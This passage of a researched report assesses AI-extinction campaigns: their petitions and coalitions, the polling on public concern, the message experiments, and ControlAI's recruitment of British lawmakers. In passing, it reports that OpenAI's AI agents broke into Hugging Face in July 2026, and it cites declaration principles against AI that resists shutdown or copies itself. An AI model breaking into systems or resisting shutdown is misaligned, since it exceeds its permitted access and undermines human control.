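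People can therefore sign without expecting extinction, and without deciding whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, quotes signatories who differ on the second point. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio talked about what scientists must do to advance safely towards superintelligence. But the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to build it at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral. They agree that nobody should build it now, but would probably disagree about when to lift the prohibition.

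The statement's main achievement was the range of its signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the most senior officer in the American armed forces. Conservatives and Democrats who shared their concern could now cite someone from their own side, such as Bannon or Rice. However, the best-known political signatories had left office, so they had less to lose by signing and could not vote on a ban.

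At least 70 per cent of the signatures on the 2025 superintelligence statement came in its first autumn. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on launch day, and the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 by that evening. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 later that autumn. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, more than twice the final count for the institute's 2023 letter.

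About 5,000 of the signatures came through Ekō, an online campaigning organisation. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) noted on a discussion forum that signing through Ekō seemed to involve less checking. The Future of Life Institute says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names it publishes on its letters. Removing every Ekō signature would reduce the total by only 7 per cent.

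The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't endorse the status quo, including people who were unsure or who wanted rapid development with a few rules. The 64 per cent figure is a much better measure of support for the statement's demand.

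According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the 2023 letter also made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace.

### How wording decides who can sign

AI company staff find it easier to sign a text that doesn't ask their employer to stop. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the American government to help make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

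Popular video creators have backed a broader demand, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and doesn't mention superintelligence in the text people sign. Its supporters include Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt, and the creators together claim more than 300 million subscribers. The table compares these texts with the institute's March 2026 declaration.

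| Text | What signatories ask for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until two conditions hold | Scientists, broadcasters, clergy, former officials |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | 33 principles, including a prohibition | Union bodies, religious and family groups, AI safety campaigns |
| Pacing the Frontier | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Staff and leaders of AI companies |
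| Team Human | A global slowdown by international agreement | Video creators and their viewers |

A campaign that cites these lists together would exaggerate its support. Amodei's signature is evidence that he wants governments to be able to slow AI development, but it gives little indication of whether he would accept a ban.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. Those who spoke to the press said Tegmark had invited them. They didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

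The institute deliberately left out the AI industry, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had supported an earlier set of principles it drew up in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies dominate such meetings through their size and money. At New Orleans, 94 per cent of those present approved even the least popular position. The institute had chosen the guests, and many were already fed up with technology companies, which makes the level of agreement less surprising.

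The Future of Life Institute wrote the declaration's preamble itself, according to its page for the meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) says that the declaration came out of several workshops and that the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend.

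*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) groups its principles under five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches, and a prohibition on superintelligence |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies or government bailouts |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots, and labels on AI content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Data rights, and no legal personhood for AI |
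| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives |

The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. Six of the seven principles in the first group, including the call for the prohibition, deal with human control of powerful systems, which is the campaigners' main concern. Most of the other 27 would be just as reasonable if AI could never threaten human survival.

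The prohibition is also slightly weaker than in October. The earlier statement required scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, but the declaration requires agreement only that they *can*. Scientists might accept that a careful laboratory could build it safely, yet expect the companies racing to build it to fail to do so safely.

Another principle, which could restrict companies much sooner, would bar developers from designing AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. If a government enforced the part about self-improvement, it could stop some of the automated AI research that Alex Sobel's British bill would ban. A broad text can therefore include strong demands that supporters attracted by the principles on children may not notice.

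The endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and ControlAI. The list also names "Pause AI", which probably means PauseAI US, since Holly Elmore signed under that name. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is a separate body and did not. Nguyen's article had to correct this after the Future of Life Institute supplied the wrong name. The list is long, but it includes Travel Lemming and sportphotoevents.com and repeats some names.

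### What each side gains

Unions and churches have members who vote and who already trust their leaders. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself, but she expected lawmakers to get nervous if it campaigned alongside other unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party.

Religious groups also have reasons to want help. Richardson, a participant from the G20 Interfaith Forum, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that religious communities offer networks of trust and moral grounding, but that many feel unprepared to deal with AI. The institute can give them information and staff time. It employs a moral theologian to work with American faith groups and an organiser to build links with unions. It also provided the New Orleans meeting, polling and well-known scientists such as Bengio and Russell, who can answer the charge that the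 signatories don't understand the technology.

Churches and unions can work together without AI safety groups. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told a Vatican conference that the Catholic Church offers labour "validation that humanity has to be at the center" of the AI revolution (McLellan, *At Vatican conference, labor leader critiques AI execs*, September 2026). The two could build a large campaign about work and human dignity that had little to do with superintelligence.

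Endorsing the declaration does not commit an organisation to campaign for a ban. The page for the New Orleans meeting says signatories agree with the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, endorsed them but said some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

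The prohibition can also disappear when organisers simplify the text for the public. Ekō's *The Human Statement*, a petition page for the declaration, opens with a summary that calls for AI that people can understand, AI that people can guide and override, and accountability to those it affects. The page links to the full text, but the summary leaves out superintelligence. About 340,000 people had signed by September 2026, towards a target of a million. Another Ekō sign-up page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is mostly about billionaires, surveillance, children and rising bills, with one line about AI that could "wipe us out".

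### One message or several

ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about how many subjects a campaign should raise. ControlAI wants its staff to talk only about extinction, while PauseAI also uses job losses to introduce people to the risk of extinction. But PauseAI makes only one demand, because da Rui and Fournes believe people can't rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

ControlAI endorsed a declaration with 32 principles besides the prohibition, which seems inconsistent with its rule. It can reasonably reply that signing takes almost no staff time. But ControlAI tells lawmakers that extinction deserves their undivided attention, and a lawmaker who sees that it has also endorsed demands for chatbot labels may wonder how seriously to take that claim.

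Ekō's petition, which has a broad message, has 340,000 signatures, almost five times as many as the Statement on Superintelligence. The broad message may have helped, but much of the gap may come from Ekō's reach. Its director says it has 23 million members, and the signatures equal only about 1.5 per cent of that. PauseAI's French campaign on jobs got people to write emails and demonstrate, but it is unclear how many of them later supported a pause for reasons other than jobs.

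There is also good evidence that a narrow message can still attract support. More than 125 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's campaign statement even though it mentions extinction. PauseAI UK's march in November 2026 was larger than its joint march with Pull the Plug in February, though alarming news about AI between the two marches probably helped.

Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), released with the declaration, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February and found that 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support, while 9 per cent disagreed. Support for off-switches was higher, at 83 per cent. These results suggest that campaigners have little reason to hide their call for a prohibition. But the question about superintelligence didn't mention extinction or a ban's drawbacks, so the poll can't show whether ControlAI's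 message would be as popular.

Ekō could test whether its 340,000 signatories care about superintelligence by asking them all to write to a lawmaker in support of the prohibition. About 2 per cent of ControlAI's subscribers respond to such requests, and the same rate here would produce 6,800 messages. A much lower rate would suggest that most had signed for other reasons, though it might also mean that petition signers are less active than subscribers.

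### What the allies did after signing

Most known activity after signing has been further organising. Richardson asked the interfaith forum's readers to add their names, and Ekō has promised to deliver its petition to policymakers and company executives. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, started the Pro-Human AI Coalition with people from Project Liberty and elsewhere. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations. It lists five areas of work, from coordinating policy to designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", and does not mention a prohibition on superintelligence in any of them.

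The Vatican has done more than most churches to bring AI risk to a wide audience. In July 2026 it hosted a meeting of Nobel laureates and others on AI and nuclear war that produced a joint declaration. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the organisers presented the meeting as a response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (Dumont, 2026) describes human dignity as the declaration's central demand. Benanti had signed the Statement on Superintelligence nine months earlier, but the Pope had his own reasons to speak about AI, so the institute can claim little credit for the Vatican's involvement.

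No confirmed report shows that either text led a union to strike over superintelligence or a church to organise sermons about it. Some pastors may have preached on the subject unnoticed, since sermons seldom leave a public record, but a strike would probably have been reported.

The Future of Life Institute is a charity and can't endorse candidates, so any effort to turn signatures into votes would have to come from its allies. Its communications director named Bernie Sanders, alongside Bannon, Beck and Ralph Nader, as "fighting for the same thing". Sanders went on to propose a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, but no known evidence links his bill to the declaration.

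The institute's clearest success with a serving politician concerned AI companions rather than extinction risk. Five days after the declaration came out, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions, according to a summary published alongside Hardin's release. The project was to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. It fits the declaration's principles on children, and DeSantis could support it without taking a position on superintelligence.

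## Did the campaigns change public opinion?

Polls on AI often mix up four things that the campaigns might have changed: whether people have heard the argument that AI could cause extinction, whether they believe it, whether they support a pause or ban, and whether they care more about this issue than about others. Each can change without the rest. For example, someone may support a ban on superintelligence because she fears losing her job, and someone who expects extinction may still vote based on food prices.

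Pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly to measure change. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare and mostly American.

### Who has heard the argument

Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the longest series, with five readings of how much Americans have heard or read about AI in general. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 33 per cent in the summer of 2023, 40 per cent in August 2024 and 47 per cent in June 2025. It was 48 per cent in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 people. The last two readings are not quite comparable, because Pew had dropped a sentence defining AI from the question by February 2026. Still, awareness hardly grew during the months when MIRI's book and the Statement on Superintelligence came out.

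People can hear a lot about AI without hearing that it might kill everyone. When Pew Research Center asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction. No pollster is known to have repeatedly asked the public whether they have heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

Internet searches are a rough substitute for direct measures of opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The close timing is the clearest sign that a public statement about extinction made people curious. But there were very few searches even then, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on the number.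 Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news about chatbots and teenage suicide sent them up. The data end too early to cover the campaigns of 2026.

### Who believes it

The best series on belief comes from YouGov, which first asked American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs reports a third result from late 2024. In March 2026 YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" instead of AI.

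| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2026 ("a technology") | No confirmed figure | 41% |

Concern fell by ten points in the first twenty months, far more than sampling error can explain. The first poll was taken within weeks of the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article, so it may have measured a temporary rise in concern caused by the publicity of 2023. This is a guess, because nobody asked the question before the letter.

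Concern rose again between March and mid-2025, according to a later YouGov article. The 2026 figure is harder to interpret because "a technology" could include nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Nothing in the series suggests that more Americans feared extinction from AI in early 2026 than in the spring of 2023. The series has no confirmed results from after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

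People can also be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of an apocalypse, an even smaller share picked AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) used the most demanding method, asking people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years without giving them a list. Climate change came first, with 58 per cent.

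| What people had to do | Share who gave AI |
|---|---|
| Say they were concerned that AI would end the human race (US, late 2024) | 36% |
| Say extinction from AI was likely (US voters, mid-2026) | 27% |
| Pick robots or AI from a list of causes of an apocalypse | 16% |
| Name AI unprompted among the three likeliest causes of extinction (UK, 2024) | 9% |

These polls differ in date, country and method, but their results are consistent with many people worrying about AI when a pollster raises the subject and seldom thinking about it otherwise. A Yahoo poll from October 2025 also fits this pattern. Android Central reported that most of the 1,770 respondents thought AI would destroy humanity one day, yet 61 per cent of them thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, but few respondents had probably thought through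 how both could come true.

The Center for AI Safety's statement makes a poor survey question for a different reason, because it combines belief in extinction risk with a judgement about how important that risk is. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, an analysis of answers from 2023, found that the most common objection was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

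### Support for a pause or a ban

Campaigners commission many of the polls on a pause or a ban. The table compares some of these polls with independent ones on nearly the same subject. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives the independent figure on regulation.

| Subject | Campaigners' poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 69% agree with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has strong public support (Future of Life Institute, February 2026, likely voters) | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, February 2026, adults) |
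| Regulation | 73% want robust regulation (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 59% want strict regulation because of the risks, 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers University, August 2026) |

The results on slowing down are close, so campaigners have not invented the public's unease. But Pew did not ask about a law, and someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to forbid any of it. The results on regulation differ more. Rutgers gave people a respectable alternative by mentioning innovation as a reason to regulate less, which may account for much of the difference.

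An Australian poll shows how much the answers offered can affect the results. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that the most popular option was a balance between safety and innovation. Without that option, 69 per cent chose strict rules over minimal ones. A campaigner could truthfully report either result, but the second would attract more attention.

Polls on general mood vary in the same way. In 2025 Pew found Americans much more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to a summary in the Social Science Research Council's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) described them as ambivalent, with positive feeling and concern both rising. When YouGov (2026) let people choose several words for their feelings in spring 2026, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned".

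Nobody has published good data on how support for a ban has changed over time. Support was five points higher in the Future of Life Institute's second poll than in its first, but the institute asked a different group a different question, which could easily explain the rise.

People who support a pause in AI development do not necessarily accept the argument about extinction. In a 2026 JUST Capital poll, 21 per cent of Americans who supported a pause most wanted it to address privacy and data security. Another 20 per cent chose safety, loss of control or harm from AI, a category much broader than extinction. Of all Americans polled, 40 per cent thought that losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused. Support for a ban would probably be lower if the question mentioned this drawback.

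Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that people also supported six milder policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners for those policies therefore have little need to convince people of the extinction risk. It is much less certain that a lasting ban could win support this way, because people would have to give up more.

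### How much people care

The campaigns' weakest result is in how highly voters rank AI as an issue. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI that high. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and did rank it that high, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Rounding makes this ratio uncertain, but people who expected extinction seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue.

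AI also ranks low among public concerns in surveys elsewhere. Futurion's *Under ytan*, a 2026 Swedish version of a five-country survey from the year before, placed the use of AI 15th among 19 social problems. The original survey had placed it among the lowest. Futurion also cites American research in which AI had grown in importance faster than any other issue over the past year. That is encouraging for the campaigns, but an issue can grow fast from a low base and still be far from the top ten that ControlAI is aiming for.

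### The reported fall from 67 to 36 per cent

A forum post about AI campaigning attributes to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, the finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If this were right, concern would have nearly halved while the campaigns were warning about loss of control.

The Seismic Foundation's own accounts do not support the figure. The press release for its survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), lists the main findings and mentions no such fall. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single round of interviews cannot show a two-year trend. If the earlier figure is genuine, it must come from another poll, with a different sample and quite possibly a different question.

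A November 2025 paper by Seismic staff and others also contradicts it. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent, and cited the June survey as part of their evidence. They had reason to report a collapse if they had found one, because it would have supported their argument that warnings about extinction do not work.

One possible explanation is that somebody compared figures that were counted in different ways. Surveys usually offer several degrees of concern, and the result depends on which of them the pollster adds together. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that, of 1,509 Americans surveyed, 85 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about losing human oversight, 58 per cent were very or extremely concerned, and 31 per cent were extremely concerned. Comparing the first figure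 with the last would suggest a fall of 54 percentage points, even though both come from the same week's answers.

Question wording also matters. The Swedish survey asks about AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which is much closer to the campaigners' argument than "loss of human oversight". For example, a company that lets software reject job applicants has lost some human oversight, but no machine has escaped control. Without the two original questions, the 67 and 36 per cent figures are not evidence of a decline.

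### Experiments with messages

Experiments can show whether a message changes minds, because researchers decide at random who sees it. The largest such study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

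The experiments are good evidence that the message can change attitudes at least briefly, and they count against critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias. However, reading a headline in a survey is different from scrolling past one on a busy screen, and the experiments measured concern rather than willingness to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

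They explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and remember things better when they can relate them to themselves. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI. The campaign against nuclear weapons is a difficult case for this explanation, since it mobilised many people around the possible end of civilisation. They answer that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, while there are no such pictures for superintelligence.

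Their test also has more practical weaknesses. It ranks the messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people. Respondents only predicted what would persuade them and didn't have to sign anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and seldom connected the problem with politics.

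Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In its funding application on Manifund, it wrote that "virtually no empirical research" existed on how to mobilise people around AI. It planned to divide participants into eight groups, most of which would each read about a different harm, and to offer a chance to sign a petition. In March 2026 it reported on the British experiment, which involved 3,467 adults.

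| Harm people read about | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is stronger evidence than a stated intention. But the scores are hard to interpret because they appear to be relative to the best message. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers acted, or that the extinction message moved a seventh as many people as the best message. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences in signing of about 8 percentage points or more.

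The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare, and concludes that this harm is the most likely to cause protests. The research's scores for willingness to act do not support that conclusion, because environmental damage ranked first.

These results count against ControlAI's hope that a plain warning about extinction will win over the general public. They matter less to an organisation that needs a few thousand committed volunteers, because the message can strongly move a small group without changing the average much. Such a group may explain PauseAI's surge of sign-ups in September 2026.

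No confirmed follow-up shows whether any of these messages had an effect that lasted even a week. Some of the most impressive results also come from the weakest study designs. In a pilot by Wilson, 79 per cent of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had made them more concerned. But people who have just read a warning can usually guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and may report a change that didn't happen. A better test would randomly assign people to read either the material or something unrelated, then compare how concerned the two groups were.

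### Other reasons for concern

Even where concern has clearly risen, factors other than the campaigns contributed a lot. One is that far more people now use AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who interact with it several times a day or more rose from 22 per cent in February 2024 to 36 per cent two years later. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), 58 per cent of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years before.

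The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell over the past year from 31 to 27 per cent overall, and from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30, who are the most likely to be looking for a first job. A poor market for junior staff might produce this pattern, but it is not obvious that a campaign about extinction would.

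Rutgers University found that 30 per cent of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, compared with 19 per cent in late 2024. The second survey took place a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, but also after nearly two years of layoffs, chatbot scandals, data-centre disputes and campaign advertising. Comparing the two surveys cannot show how much each of these contributed to the increase. Even professionals seem to respond to events like the break-in. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey of national security leaders in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, was sure that the later loss-of-control incidents would have changed its results.

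Two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) offer a better chance to measure the effect of the break-in. The center asked a representative online panel the same core questions about AI both times, surveying 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. If enough responses came in both before and after the break-in, researchers could compare the two groups, and a third round would show whether any change lasted. This would still measure the effect of the news, not of the campaigns.

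The effects of the news and the campaigns are not fully separate. Someone who reads that AI agents have attacked a company needs an explanation of what it means, and the campaigns had spent three years supplying one. The same story might have caused less alarm if nobody had been warning about loss of control. A poll cannot confirm this, because it cannot measure how Americans would have reacted to the break-in without the campaigns.

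### How to isolate a campaign's effect

An organisation could estimate the effect of its advertising on public opinion by running it in some places and not in others. It would divide part of the country into, say, 200 areas and pair those with similar politics, incomes and use of AI. A coin toss would decide which area in each pair saw the advertisements, for perhaps eight weeks. People in both groups of areas would read the same national news and use the same chatbots, so any difference in opinion that emerged would probably come from the advertising.

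Pollsters independent of the campaign would ask the same questions before the advertisements, just after them and three months later. They would need to ask separately whether people had heard the argument, thought extinction likely, supported a ban when told its costs, and ranked AI among their top issues. The researchers should also count messages to Congress from each area's residents, since these show action as well as opinion.

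The sample depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For two groups of unrelated people, the standard formula is:

People needed in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who hold an opinion without the advertising and p₂ the share who hold it with the advertising. The figure 7.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a rise from 40 to 43 per cent, each group needs about 4,200 people.

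People in the same area tend to think alike, however, so each extra interview there adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people interviewed in each area and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between areas. If ρ is 0.01, the study needs about 73 people in each of the 200 areas, or roughly 14,600 in every round. However many people it interviewed in those areas, it could not reliably detect a change of less than about two points unless the pairing removed much of the difference between areas.

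The larger campaigns could afford this. If the areas averaged 150,000 residents, half of the areas would contain 15 million people. Advertising to them would cost some $4 million at about 27 cents a person, which is what the Future of Life Institute could have spent in its five states. Social Change Lab budgeted about $4 for each participant, and at that price three rounds of interviews would cost about $180,000. Finding enough people in small areas would make the interviews more expensive, but they would still be a small part of the total cost.

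A cheaper version would randomise individuals. An online platform can withhold an advertisement from a random group of users, then survey both them and users who saw it. This avoids the problem of similar neighbours, but it doesn't measure the effect of conversations between friends, which PauseAI in particular considers essential. PauseAI could test its approach by listing twice as many towns as its organisers can visit and randomly choosing half of them to visit.

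Nobody is known to have run a regional trial of this kind on extinction risk. The Future of Life Institute's campaign began in only five states, which could have allowed a comparison with the others, but the institute did not say it had chosen them at random, and five are too few for a reliable comparison. ControlAI may have a better opportunity if it receives the money it has asked for, because it is already considering concentrating its advertising on part of the United States.

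## Did the campaigns change law or company conduct?

A campaign can advertise in some towns and leave out others, but nobody can run Congress twice. To judge whether a campaign changed a law or a company's behaviour, an outsider has to rely on the public record and ask four questions:

1. Did the change come after the campaign's work, and soon enough for that work to have caused it?
2. Does anything on record connect the campaign with the people who made the decision?
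3. What else could have caused the change?
4. What would probably have happened without the campaign?

Timing can rule out a campaign's claim to have influenced a decision but rarely proves it, because an organisation that campaigns every month will have been active shortly before almost any decision. Records of contact are more useful. A minister's statement that a briefing changed her mind is good evidence, as is a law that copies a campaign's wording. A meeting shows only that the campaign had a chance to persuade someone. ControlAI's claim to have defeated an exemption in the EU AI Act has even weaker support, because ControlAI names nobody it persuaded.

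A campaign may have contributed to a change even when the change had another cause. For example, an accident may make a politician want to act, while a campaign suggests what to do.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

The Torchbearer assessment by lgonza and a co-author, published in May 2026, compares ControlAI's work in the British legislatures with eight other campaigns. It concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most "resource-efficient" in recent British political history, and that more money for it would be very well spent. The assessment describes Torchbearer's ties to ControlAI as a conflict of interest. The comparison was fairly demanding, since all eight campaigns are well known and had some success.

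The table covers the campaigns that recruited members of the Westminster Parliament. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the number of lawmakers recruited per month of the campaign, per staff member who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Months | Staff working on Parliament | Lawmakers per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | 93 | 16 | About 3 | 1.9 |
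| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 1 to 2 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 36 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion on climate law | 412 | 42 | 10 to 20 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
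| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak | 180 | 3 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | 375 | 480 | 6 to 8 | 0.1 |

The other two campaigns, by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign and Greenpeace, collected pledges from local councillors and from voters.

Zero Hour did at least as well as ControlAI per month of staff time. The assessment's total of 125 lawmakers for ControlAI includes 32 from the devolved legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's are MPs or peers. Counting all 125 gives ControlAI 2.6 per staff-month, which is within Zero Hour's range. The gap is wider for MPs alone, with about 1.0 per staff-month for ControlAI (about 46 MPs) and between 1.5 and 2.9 for Zero Hour (192 MPs). Counting from September 2024, the earlier possible start of ControlAI's campaign, would lower its result further.

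However, these figures leave out a lot of work by other people. Zero Hour has about 15 staff, mostly volunteers, and more than 75,000 registered supporters who lobby their own MPs. Counted across its whole team, ControlAI gained 0.4 to 0.6 Westminster lawmakers per person per month, while Zero Hour gained about 0.25. This comparison understates both groups' efficiency, because many ControlAI staff work on other countries or on the media, and volunteers, who make up most of Zero Hour's team, seldom work full-time. ControlAI is probably about as efficient as other good campaigns, but the evidence doesn't support calling it exceptional.

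ControlAI started with a much less familiar issue than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge won Boris Johnson's support within ten days, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted its referendum. According to the assessment, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI began. That is a reasonable argument for being impressed by ControlAI's results, although nobody can say how many more signatures it would have won on a familiar issue.

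The assessment also rates both ControlAI and Zero Hour "high" for the commitment they ask of lawmakers, and gives publicly backing specific legislation as an example of a high commitment. Zero Hour asks for that, but ControlAI's statement names no bill and calls on the government to keep a promise it has already made, so "moderate" would be a fairer rating for ControlAI. The Big Ask's 412 MPs committed to even less, because signing a motion of that kind amounts to adding a name to a list.

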